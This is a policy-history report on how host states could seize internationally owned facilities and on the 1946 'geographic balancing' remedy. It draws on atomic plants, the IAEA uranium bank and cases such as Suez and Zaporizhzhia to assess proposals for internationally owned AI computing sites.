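# Host-State Seizure of Internationally Owned Facilities and the Geographic Balancing Remedy, from Atomic Plants to AI Data Centers

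## What an internationally owned facility is and why its host could take it

An internationally owned facility is a plant, store or laboratory that belongs to a body set up by several states, not to the host state, whose territory it occupies. Nearly every such facility has a host because almost all usable land is under some government. The host can take the facility because it has police and an army nearby, which the owner usually lacks. A seizure occurs when the host takes physical control of the facility against the owner's will, regardless of the treaty's terms on title.

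American officials ran into this problem in 1946, while they were planning to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under one international owner. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the U.S. Congress, Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, headed a policy committee, and a Board of Consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, did the technical work. Bernard Baruch took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The talks had reached stalemate by May 1948 and stopped in November 1949, the year the Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device. Nobody built any of the plants. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a review of the years 1944 to 1951, concludes that radical schemes of this sort can win broad support that is nonetheless "tenuous and cynical".

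The consultants' study was published in March 1946 as the U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which the department issued as a basis for discussion and not as policy. It is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the text. The consultants conceded that a host could take a plant by force. Their remedy was to spread similar plants among the nations, so that no state would gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. They called the goal "strategic balance," and this report calls the method geographic balancing. The method matters again because some writers now propose international ownership of the largest AI computing sites, which would also sit in host states that might seize them.

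### What the Atomic Development Authority was to own

The international owner proposed in 1946 was the Atomic Development Authority, a new body under the United Nations. The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if the installation, as it stood or after "subtle alterations", solved one of the three problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into material that explodes, or building the weapon. The Authority would take charge of all dangerous activities. According to the functions chapter in Atomic Archive's text, it would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, work the mines, run the refineries and hold the stockpiles. It would also build and operate the plants that make bomb material, like those the United States then had at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. The Authority would be responsible for research on atomic explosives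 too, because the consultants wanted it to learn of any new danger before anyone else did.

States and companies would keep the rest under licence, including small research reactors, the production of radioactive tracers for medicine and, some years later, power reactors running on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, because the dangerous reactors made the fuel. Roughly half of all atomic power would therefore come from the Authority's own plants, the most sensitive sites in the system. These plants would supply the countries around them, with the host taking delivery of the power at the plant's edge and distributing it.

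The consultants preferred international ownership to inspection of national plants because peaceful and military work are the same for much of the way from ore to finished product. An inspector at a national plant must therefore judge what the operator intends. Atomic Archive's text estimates that one uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a job. A body that only policed would also fall behind the field and miss new routes to a bomb. Under international ownership, only the Authority may mine uranium, so any national mine is a violation and nobody has to prove what the ore is for. The consultants called this a "red light", according to Atomic Archive's chapter on rivalry.

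That is a strong case against inspection alone, but ownership carries its own risk. In 1946 the large plants for making bomb material that the consultants discussed were all in the United States. An Authority that built similar plants abroad would put the means of making bomb material in states that had none, and would have to rely on its legal title to keep those states from taking the plants.

### From ore to bomb

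Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two kinds of atom, called isotopes, which behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. About one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the very fast chain reaction of a bomb, and nearly all the others are uranium-238. A separation plant sorts them by weight. It turns uranium into a gas and passes it through many stages, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 a little. The plants of 1946 pushed the gas through porous barriers, and modern ones spin it in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90 percent.

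Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, which those percentages don't show. Natural uranium has one uranium-235 atom in 140, and reactor fuel has about one in 20. Getting from the first to the second means discarding 120 of the 139 unwanted atoms, which leaves only 19 to remove to reach nearly pure uranium-235. By the standard measure of separation effort, uranium at 4.95 percent has already had about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent. A state that seizes a stock of reactor fuel has no bomb material, but if it also has a separation plant, most of the work of making some is already done.

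The other route uses a reactor, where neutrons from the chain reaction turn some of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it without separating isotopes, but the used fuel is so radioactive that they must handle it remotely behind heavy shielding. On either route, the state must then shape the material and build a weapon around it. A state that seizes a facility can therefore gain both a stock of material and a machine for making more, though the machine is useful only if the state can keep it running.

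### Owner, operator and host: the uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The internationally owned plants proposed in 1946 were never built, so the nearest working example is a fuel store. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear work, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. States that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel for political reasons can buy from it as a last resort. The IAEA says the reserve holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to run a reactor that can power a large city for three years. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023) calls it the only such bank in the world. Because the bank only stores uranium, Kazakhstan has less reason to seize it than it would a separation plant, and it has no separation plant of its own where it could enrich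 the uranium further. The bank is a useful example here because the IAEA and Kazakhstan wrote down who holds what.

On paper, the IAEA's legal position in Kazakhstan is strong. Under the Republic of Kazakhstan's ratification law, *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), the uranium belongs to the agency, and no Kazakh court, ministry or legislature may search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate it. The store is inviolable, and outsiders ordinarily need the IAEA Director General's consent to enter. Russia also keeps a fuel reserve on its own soil, at Angarsk, for the IAEA to draw on, but Russia owns that uranium until the agency buys it. In *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Zoryana Vovchok concluded that the Russian terms therefore could not serve as a model for an IAEA bank, which needed immunities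 like those of the agency's own headquarters.

A Kazakh company with a Kazakh licence handles daily operation, which includes receiving, moving, weighing and sampling the cylinders. Kazakhstan pays for the staff, heating and electricity, and the IAEA pays one euro a year for storage. The agency can put its own locks and seals on its property and install monitoring equipment. Its people have a right of access, though Kazakhstan may escort them.

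The host keeps control of the territory. Kazakh law applies at the store except where the agreement provides otherwise. Kazakh police guard its boundary, and Article XIV makes the Kazakh authorities responsible for its physical security. The IAEA's *Safety, security and safeguards* page confirms that Kazakh legal requirements govern the matter. Officials may enter without the Director General's consent in an actual or threatened emergency. The agreement lists "forcible seizure" among the risks that the IAEA's monitoring equipment should help to guard against, but a camera can only report a seizure, and the host's police would have to stop it. This works well enough against thieves or a terrorist group, but not if the government itself decides to take the uranium, because the police guarding it are the government's own. The IAEA could then start arbitration, a procedure that allows a party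 six months to name its arbitrator.

Nothing suggests that Kazakhstan has any such plan, and the weakness does not come from careless drafting. Even if the IAEA ran the store with its own staff, they would still need Kazakh visas, roads and electricity, and they would still live among Kazakh police. The consultants of 1946 proposed that stronger arrangement, with an international body as both owner and operator, but still did not think the Authority could defend its plants against the "overwhelming power of the nation in which they are situated". They wrote that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" (organization chapter, Atomic Archive text).

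A larger guard would not obviously help. A force able to hold a plant against the host's army would amount to a foreign garrison, which few governments would accept from an international body. Some states keep bases in unwilling host countries, but they rely on their own power to hold them. An international plant that relied on one state's power for protection would in practice belong to that state.

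The choice of site makes the seizure problem slightly worse. The IAEA's staff advised placing the uranium bank at an existing enrichment or fuel plant, because such plants can empty and refill a damaged cylinder. The advice is sensible, but following it would tend to place the material with the hosts best equipped to use it if they seized it.

### From chips to a frontier model

A frontier AI model, one at the leading edge of capability, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and successful work on tasks. All of this takes compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. The largest models need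 tens of thousands of chips or more, connected by very fast links because the chips must keep combining their results. Such a group of chips is called a training cluster, and it needs electricity on the scale of a power station's output and enough cooling to remove the heat.

Training a model takes the developer's staff as well as chips and power. They choose the data, design the model, and notice and fix problems during a run. Much of what they know is unpublished, and these algorithmic secrets let one team get a better model than another from the same compute. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips for any one user, but serving millions of users or large numbers of automated agents can also fill a data center.

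The comparison with atomic energy holds for part of the production chain. Like a uranium separation plant, an AI cluster is large, expensive and fixed in place, and it uses a lot of power. Model weights correspond to the enriched uranium, the product the plant exists to make, but using them does not consume them and copying them costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a single portable drive.

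Different parties can own a data center, operate it and control the territory it stands on, as with a uranium store. The difference is that engineers can run a cluster from another continent, so an international owner need not keep its most valuable people within the host's reach. The host would still control the ground, the grid connection and the cables. It could enter the site and cut the owner off, but it might be left with machines and no passwords, software or staff to run them.

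### Four threats

Article IX of the IAEA statute, in force since 1957, requires the agency to protect its material from bad weather, unauthorized removal or diversion, damage including sabotage, and forcible seizure. All of these dangers except weather carry over to AI, where copying is an additional danger.

In an outside attack, another state or an armed group destroys or disables the facility. This denies the plant to others but does not give it to the attacker. The host is usually the facility's best defender against such an attack.

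Covert diversion is the slow removal of something valuable while the facility appears to work normally. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare what came in with what is left, and in Kazakhstan the operator must also log each entry to the store. At a data center, an insider or a host with access to the systems could divert computing time by running an unauthorized training job or using a model in secret. No physical material would be missing afterwards, so the evidence would be in usage records, which the same insider might be able to alter.

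Theft by copying leaves the original in place. Atomic planners knew of a version of this problem, since evidence of Soviet espionage in Canada came out in early 1946. Wu judges it hard to assess how much spying sped up the Soviet bomb. Someone who stole atomic knowledge still had to mine ore and build plants, but someone who copies model weights has the finished product and can run it on any suitable chips they already have.

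In an open seizure, the host's own forces enter the facility, the owner loses control, and other governments probably know within hours. The consultants counted on that publicity. They expected a seizure to serve as a "danger signal" that would give other nations time to respond, and they proposed geographic balancing so that those nations would have plants of their own to respond with. Balancing is a remedy for open seizure in particular, because an equal plant in a rival's territory does nothing to reveal a diversion or recover a copied file. The remaining questions are whether spreading facilities among states would make open seizure pointless, and whether it would do so for AI, where the host would be taking chips, a power supply and whatever weights were stored on the site that day.

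## The 1946 argument for spreading atomic plants among nations

The consultants argued for geographic balancing in a few paragraphs of their chapter on how the Authority should be organized. They did not set the argument out in formal steps, and one step has to come from a later chapter. The argument below is drawn from Atomic Archive's text, with the steps put in order.

1. Peace may fail. A state may turn to aggression again, and the United Nations or the Authority may collapse, so the protection has to work even when neither body does.
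2. The Authority cannot hold a plant against the host state's army, and a UN guard could be only a token.
3. Other nations will have similar plants and materials on their own soil, so a seizure by one need not put the rest at a disadvantage.
4. Everyone will see a seizure at once and understand what it means.
5. The seizing state will still need a long time, which the consultants put at a year or more, to make enough bombs to affect a war.
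6. The other states will use that time to arm themselves or to act against the seizing state.

The consultants concluded that a seizure would bring no immediate tactical advantage and that no major power need feel insecure.

The first two premises rule out relying on a guard or on an international council, which might well collapse in the kind of crisis that would tempt a state to seize a plant. A plant on a country's own soil would remain even if the council collapsed. Few other schemes of international control have this feature, and it is the greatest strength of the 1946 argument.

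The third premise was also meant to calm fears in peacetime. The consultants wrote that because Hanford, Oak Ridge and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States, other nations could rely only on American good intentions or on their own secret atomic work. They expected a country that feared the United States to feel safer only once the Authority was running similar plants inside that country's borders. Its government would then presumably have less reason to start a secret program.

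The fourth premise concerns public opinion. The consultants wanted danger signals to be "clear, simple, and vivid" because governments would need their citizens' support to respond. According to Wu, two senior members of the policy committee, Acheson and James Conant, called the whole plan a "warning device".

The consultants argued the sixth premise least. In their chapter on the transition, also in Atomic Archive's text, they say that a seizure would leave other nations able to take counter-actions, alone or together. They add that the plan would give Americans time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities". The remedy for one seizure is therefore for the other hosts to seize the plants on their own soil. Balancing protects the states that have plants but not the Authority, which would lose everything it owned as soon as the remedy was used.

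Geographic balancing also does little for a state without a plant, which would have to rely on a friendly power that had one, much as it would with no Authority at all. The consultants' conclusion mentions only the major powers, which suggests that they knew this.

Countries with equal plants would still have differed in their ability to use them. The consultants wanted the Authority to recruit its staff from many countries, so a host that seized a plant might find that many of the people who knew how to run it were foreigners. American engineers already had experience that, according to the consultants, people could gain only by making atomic weapons. The plan would have spread that knowledge in time, but for some years a plant in Tennessee would have been more useful to its host than an identical one elsewhere.

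### Who would get a plant, and where

The consultants thought that the Authority's charter would probably have to contain a systematic plan for locating its plants and stocks. Otherwise, an administrator choosing a site could shift the military balance. According to Wu, the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which negotiated on control from 1946, took the same view in its second report of September 1947, holding that the treaty should settle the principles of distribution. Its later talks turned to quotas.

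The consultants proposed to distribute the dangerous plants among countries on strategic grounds, but to let each host choose the site within its borders to suit its economic and social needs. This concession was sensible because the plants would produce large amounts of power and a government would want them near its industry. But it would also let a host choose a site that its own army could reach quickly and other states would find hard to attack.

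The consultants suggested a different rule for the safer power reactors that nations would run under licence. Countries might bid for them, and those with plenty of coal, oil or water power would bid less than those with expensive power. The reactors would then go where people most needed the electricity, with no attempt at military balance.

In the chapter on the Authority's functions, the consultants asked how it could send by-product power to the areas that needed it and still keep a strategic balance, and how it could stop stocks from growing large in one nation and small in another. They thought that answers could be found, but they gave no numbers and did not say what would count as equal. In Atomic Archive's text, the same chapter lets the Authority, when choosing locations, consider political and social conditions that might make control difficult. This works against balancing, because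 the countries where control is hardest may include those whose fears the plants are meant to calm.

The Soviet Union was the obvious case. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos and served on the Board of Consultants, discussed the report at Baruch's home on 5 April 1946. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by John Hancock of Baruch's delegation, records that Oppenheimer thought the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the Soviet one. He still favored making an honorable offer, to find out whether Moscow was willing to cooperate.

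### Small stockpiles and safer plants

Balancing alone would not have been enough, so the consultants added what they called "auxiliary devices": small stockpiles, safer plant design and denatured material. All three mainly supported the fifth premise, that there would be a long delay between a seizure and a useful number of bombs.

The consultants wanted stocks of bomb material kept as small as economics and engineering sensibly allowed. A state that seizes a large stock can start building weapons without running the plant, so the delay shrinks to the time needed to make them. Small stocks also support the third premise, because a modest difference between two small stocks would make few bombs.

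This measure was already in trouble by 1950. In a letter to Acheson, by then Secretary of State, Pike, the acting chairman of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, reported a great accumulation of uranium-235 and plutonium, at least in the United States. He thought these stocks and the new Soviet bomb created serious problems for carrying out the control plan. Pike also reported that atomic power had developed more slowly than hoped. That weakened the civilian reason for building plants in many countries, and a plant built mainly for balance would have had little use except to make bomb material.

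The consultants said only that the production plants should be designed to be as little dangerous as possible. Their concrete examples concern the licensed power reactors. These should have no place where an operator could insert uranium or thorium to make new bomb material, and any iron or lead in the structure should be impossible to remove. A host that wanted to misuse such a reactor would first have to rebuild it, which would take time and might be noticed. This approach could do much less for the Authority's own plants, where seizure mattered most, because their purpose was to make the dangerous material.

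### Why denaturing could not carry the weight

Denaturing means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element that spoils it as an explosive but leaves it usable as reactor fuel. The simplest case is adding uranium-238 to uranium-235. A state that seized the mixture would need a separation plant to recover the bomb material. The consultants wanted stocks denatured, or kept at low concentrations, wherever practicable. The Authority would also lease denatured fuel to nations for their licensed reactors. Time magazine wrote that the plan's effectiveness depended on denaturing.

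The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, and by 9 April it had to issue a clarification. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had convened a group of its leading scientists. Twelve of them signed the statement, which Atomic Archive reproduces, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had both served on the Board of Consultants. They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build separation plants, smaller than those at Oak Ridge but of the same general type, and process enough denatured material for a significant number of bombs. If the plants already existed, the work would take only some months. The scientists therefore advised against counting on denaturing for as much as a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

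They added that, for some materials, denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but still possible. They still expected it to help within the wider plan, and noted that the consultants had never claimed it could provide safety alone.

Their warning about existing plants is a serious problem for geographic balancing, because the Authority was to build separation plants in several countries, and a host might seize one together with a denatured stock. Denaturing would work best against a host that had only a store or a reactor. But keeping separation plants away from the hosts that held the stocks would leave those hosts without the similar facilities that the third premise requires. It is hard to see how the plan could have fully provided both long delays and matching plants.

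If the licensed reactors' fuel was only months away from use in a bomb, it mattered to the military balance. Yet nobody was proposing to balance those stocks, and under the bidding rule the most fuel might have gone to countries short of coal and oil, whatever their strategic position.

Baruch was also cautious about denaturing. In his speech to the United Nations that June, he said the public seemed to have overestimated it as a safety measure.

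### The years before there was a balance

The consultants' argument describes a system in which plants are already spread around the world, but building them abroad would have taken years. The consultants did not at first intend to discuss this transition in detail. According to Wu, their first version said little more than that a survey of raw materials had to come first.

Acheson's policy committee insisted that the consultants add a section on the stages by which the United States would give up its monopoly. Vannevar Bush, a member of the committee, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up their monopoly in one step, he argued, the Soviets would be left in the stronger position. Groves wanted the stages spelled out in detail so that Americans could see where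 they would stand if another country cheated. The consultants worried that the new section would imply distrust of other nations and put a "made-in-America stamp" on the plan. They wrote it anyway, partly because someone else would have done so if they had refused.

The published section, in Atomic Archive's text, makes control of the world's uranium and thorium the Authority's first major task. The Authority could also set up laboratories and start keeping accounts of the American plants early on. The consultants left negotiators to decide when the United States would hand over Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos, its stocks and its bombs, and when similar work would start elsewhere.

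Much of the section addresses American fears. The consultants expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years with or without a treaty, and thought international control would probably speed up the change. But the plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, and if the plan broke down at any point, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Acheson's covering letter added that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs when the Authority was set up, though it would have to stop at some stage.

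The Soviet Union would eventually have gained plants on its soil, access to American know-how and an end to the American monopoly, but the plan set no dates for any of this. In the meantime it would have had to admit the Authority's geologists and give up control of its uranium, without having a plant to seize if the scheme collapsed. These terms reassured Americans about the transition but made it dangerous for the Soviet Union. The consultants had written that other nations could find security only in American good intentions or in secret work of their own. The Authority's control of the ore would have stopped the secret work, so for some years the Soviet Union would have had only American good intentions to rely on.

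*The Beginnings of the Cold War*, an Atomic Archive history, similarly argues that the Soviets refused because the plan would have left the United States with decisive nuclear superiority until the details were settled and would have stopped the Soviet program. The United States also went ahead with a nuclear test on 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech.

The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order, with states banning and destroying atomic weapons before setting up controls. According to Wu, Soviet negotiators admitted that nobody could guarantee the second agreement. President Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. An early plant on Soviet soil would have given Moscow an immediate benefit, but also a way to make bomb material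 before anyone knew whether the controls worked. Bush's point about armies made the problem harder, since even an equal spread of atomic plants would not have balanced the Soviet army.

I would not put the whole failure down to the schedule, however.

The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Wu suspects that progress on the Soviet bomb hardened their position. The talks might have failed even with a better timetable.

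### Baruch's penalties

The consultants had left open what would happen to a state that seized a plant. Conant had advised them that punishment was a matter for the UN Security Council, according to Wu, and one consultant thought it would be presumptuous for technical advisers to recommend any. But they foresaw that a violation would probably lead to war.

This worried Baruch's team. Hancock noted that Oppenheimer seemed to have great faith that Americans would act quickly if another country broke the rules. Hancock did not share that faith. Everyone had known that Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, he wrote, and the other powers had not prepared. He doubted that Americans would readily launch an atomic attack over a violation, and he called this "the crux of the issue before us". His objection challenges the sixth premise, because a danger signal is of little use if the governments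 that see it do nothing.

In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch proposed fixing the penalties for five offenses in advance. The third was seizing any plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed. The others were illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating bomb material, willfully interfering with the Authority, and running a dangerous project without its permission. Baruch wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, from using their veto to protect a violator.

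He also kept geographic balancing. The fifth of his fourteen measures would distribute the Authority's dangerous activities throughout the world and avoid centralizing its stockpiles. At a press conference six days later, Truman endorsed the proposal with "all the provisions which are in it" (Truman Library, 1946). But Doyle (1946), a State Department official, advised Acheson that the talks should stick to what the Authority would do and leave enforcement for later.

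Balancing reduces what a state gains from a seizure, whereas punishment adds a penalty. Balancing needs no vote, because each government with a plant can respond for itself, even if the United Nations has collapsed. Punishment needs a working council, agreement that an offense has taken place, and members willing to enforce the penalty. But it can protect states that have no plants, and it might deter a host that expects to gain even after its rivals have taken over the plants on their territory.

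The consultants thought that the year or more a state would need to produce a bomb after seizing a plant gave other nations substantial time to defend themselves. Baruch estimated that it would take 12 months, or less if the state had prepared in secret, but he considered this far too short for a long debate. He noted that a country starting from nothing might need several years, so each plant built abroad would shorten the route to a bomb for a host willing to break the treaty. That is a good reason to add penalties to a balancing scheme.

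In July 1946 a UN sub-committee agreed that the Security Council should punish violations that threatened peace, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Atomic Control* (1946). The United States wanted the Authority itself to punish lesser violations, while the Soviet Union reportedly wanted it only to make recommendations to the council. The veto remained the larger obstacle. Truman (1947) recalled in his letter accepting Baruch's resignation that the Commission had accepted the American proposal by ten votes to none with two abstentions. The Soviet Union abstained because it was unwilling to give up its veto, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a U.S. government history. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

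Abolishing the veto would have changed less than one might expect from the argument over it. The council could have voted to punish the Soviet Union or the United States for seizing a plant, but enforcing that vote would have meant war with a great power. Written penalties might have helped by settling in advance that a seizure deserved a response, but Hancock doubted that the other powers would be willing to fight, and penalties could not make them willing. If they did go to war, the outcome would depend a good deal on whether they had plants of their own to take over, so Baruch still needed the balance that the consultants had proposed.

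## How host states have taken over foreign and shared facilities

Nobody built the internationally owned atomic plants proposed in 1946, so no host state could seize one. Governments have since taken over many other foreign-owned facilities, and those cases give some idea of what would happen. A seizure usually starts with a law or order claiming control, though sometimes troops arrive first. Officials enter the site and decide which staff stay and who gives them orders. The new operator then tries to keep the facility running, while the owner tries to stop the operator or make it pay compensation.

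The four cases below all differ from the 1946 problem because none of the owners was an international body. Iran and Egypt come closest, since each took a foreign company's property on its own soil. At Zaporizhzhia, an invading Russian army took a Ukrainian nuclear plant, so Russia controls the site without being its lawful host. The Dutch government took over decisions at a Chinese-owned chipmaker without taking its shares.

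### Iran's oil, 1951

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP, ran the oil fields of southwestern Iran and the refinery at Abadan, then one of the largest in the world. The British government owned a majority of its shares. In March 1951 the Iranian parliament voted to nationalize the oil industry and set up the National Iranian Oil Company to run it. Iranian officials took over the British company's offices that summer. Britain considered sending troops to Abadan but decided against it.

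Iran invited the British staff to stay on and work for the new company. They refused, and the last of them left in early October. Iranian workers could still run enough of the refinery to supply the country, but exporting oil was much harder. The British company and its partners controlled most of the tankers and the customers, and the company threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq were pumping more, so buyers had little reason to take the risk, and Iran's oil exports almost stopped.

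The owners got very little through the law. Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice, which ruled by nine votes to five in July 1952 that it had no jurisdiction. Iran's 1933 concession was a contract with a company, and the court did not accept that it was also a treaty with Britain. In August 1953 American and British intelligence helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The following year a consortium of Western companies began running the fields and the refinery, with a 40 percent share for the old owner. Iran kept the title to its oil but had again lost control of the industry.

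### The Suez Canal, 1956

On 26 July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that Egypt was nationalizing the Suez Canal Company, whose shareholders were mostly French investors and the British government. Egyptian teams entered the company's offices while he was still speaking. Egypt promised to pay the shareholders the market price of their shares and ordered the staff to stay at their posts.

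The owners hoped that Egypt could not run the canal without them. Ships needed pilots to guide them through, and most of the pilots were foreign. In September the company let the foreign pilots leave, and most did. Egypt kept traffic moving with its own pilots and others it recruited abroad. Piloting takes skill, but many sailors around the world already had most of it, and Egypt needed little else from the canal's former owners.

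The canal's customers could not easily go elsewhere either, because about two-thirds of Europe's oil came through it and the alternative was to sail around Africa. Britain and France therefore had much less leverage over Egypt than the oil company had over Iran. They turned to force and invaded with Israel at the end of October. Egypt blocked the canal by sinking ships in it, and it stayed closed until April 1957. The United States and the Soviet Union condemned the invasion, and the invaders withdrew. Egypt agreed in 1958 to compensate the shareholders, and its Suez Canal Authority has run the canal ever since.

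The attempt to retake the Suez Canal by force did more to stop traffic than the nationalization had. Military action was one of the responses the consultants of 1946 had counted on, but it can easily destroy the facility its owner wants to recover.

### Zaporizhzhia, since 2022

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, in early March 2022. Ukrainian staff kept operating the reactors with Russian soldiers on the site, and the plant supplied electricity to the Ukrainian grid for about six months, until the last reactor stopped generating in September. Russia did not claim ownership until October, when President Vladimir Putin ordered the government to take the plant into federal ownership. Ukraine, whose state company Energoatom owns the plant, rejects the claim.

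Russia has never managed to restart the plant to generate power. In 2024 the IAEA stated that all six reactors were in cold shutdown and that none should be restarted while safety and security there remained in jeopardy. A shut reactor still needs electricity to cool its fuel, and the supply has become increasingly unreliable. The Arms Control Association's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* counts ten outside power lines before the invasion and only one working by August 2026. When that line failed on 8 August, the plant had to use its diesel generators. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant suffers eighth off-site power loss* reports that the IAEA traced one of the faults to the grid "far away" from the site.

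By late November 2026 the Zaporizhzhia plant was on diesel again, according to the Greek newspaper report *Ζαπορίζια* (Ta Nea, 2026). The IAEA was trying to get Moscow and Kyiv to agree to a local ceasefire so engineers could repair the power line.

Russia has held the plant for more than four years but has had no electricity from it since the first autumn. It did deny Ukraine the plant, and if that was part of its purpose, the seizure worked, because denying an opponent a facility does not require running it.

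The IAEA has had experts at the plant since September 2022. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Russian Foreign Ministry has said that they need Russia's consent and may stay only as long as Russia considers their presence justified. Their reports on the plant's condition have been valuable, but the experts cannot return the plant to its owner. The consultants expected a United Nations guard to be in a similar position.

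### Nexperia, since 2025

Nexperia, which has its headquarters in the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech bought it in 2018. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on a list of companies subject to export restrictions. American officials later warned the Dutch that more trouble was likely unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, according to Jacobs, in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*.

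On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, citing security of supply, gave himself the final say over decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Nexperia's chief executive and placed the voting rights on Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent administration. Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer direct it, even though the Dutch state had not physically taken over any factory.

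However, Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, China, which cuts finished wafers into chips, packages them and tests them, had handled about 70 percent of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). In October China blocked exports from the plant. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to halt production of some cars and that other manufacturers searched for alternatives. Beijing lifted the ban after the American and Chinese presidents met at the end of October, and in November Karremans gave up his powers as a "show of goodwill".

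Jacobs describes this as handing control back to the Chinese owner, which is misleading because the court's measures kept much of the effect of the order the government had withdrawn. Those measures were still in force in February 2026, when the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into the company's management, as Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026) reports.

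By then the company had split in practice. The Chinese unit complained that the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, and the headquarters replied that the unit was ignoring its instructions. Each side needed the other's part of the production chain, so the split hurt both at first, but the Chinese unit soon started looking for wafers elsewhere. Its top executive claimed in August 2026 that it had gone from the wafer cutoff to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). The claim comes from an interested party through Chinese state media and may be too optimistic. Yicai Global, which also relies on the unit's management, reports that the Dongguan plant was operating again by September.

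Wingtech has fought back in the courts and through its government. A Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million) in assets of Nexperia and another Dutch company, ITEC, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). In July, China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had agreed to help the companies settle the dispute themselves. *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026) also reports that Wingtech expected to lose money in the first half of the year.

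The dispute was still unresolved in November. The court-appointed officials planned to sound out investors about a majority or minority stake, and a Dutch court had ordered Wingtech not to interfere, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech kept its ownership for more than a year after the takeover, but it may not keep it permanently.

### What the law offers an owner

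International law generally allows a state to take foreign property if the taking serves a public purpose, does not single out foreigners unfairly, and comes with compensation. Governments have argued for decades about how much compensation they owe. Many investment treaties now let an owner take a claim directly to arbitration instead of relying on its own government to sue, as the oil company had to in 1951. If the host refuses to pay, the owner can ask courts in other countries to seize the host's commercial property there.

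A host willing to pay compensation can keep the facility, as Egypt did with the Suez Canal. A host can also refuse, leaving the owner to pursue payment for years. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that Russia had broken up, and more than a decade later they were still trying to collect. If a facility could change the balance of power, the government taking it would probably consider even full compensation a small price. Paying the owner in full could still leave the other states in the danger they had set up the scheme to avoid.

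An international owner can ask for more legal protection than a private investor gets. The headquarters agreements that organizations such as the United Nations sign with their host states give them much the same immunities as the IAEA has at its uranium bank in Kazakhstan. These agreements work well in ordinary times because they bar local courts, tax offices and police from interfering, and because most hosts want to keep the organization.

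Embassies have the oldest and best-established protection of this type, but it can fail when a host is willing to accept the consequences of breaking it. In 1979, militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran, and the Iranian government endorsed the occupation. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages that December and ruled against it the following May. This time the court had jurisdiction and the law was clear, but Iran held the hostages until January 1981, when it released them under a negotiated deal in which the United States unfroze Iranian assets. The freeze had given Iran a reason to bargain.

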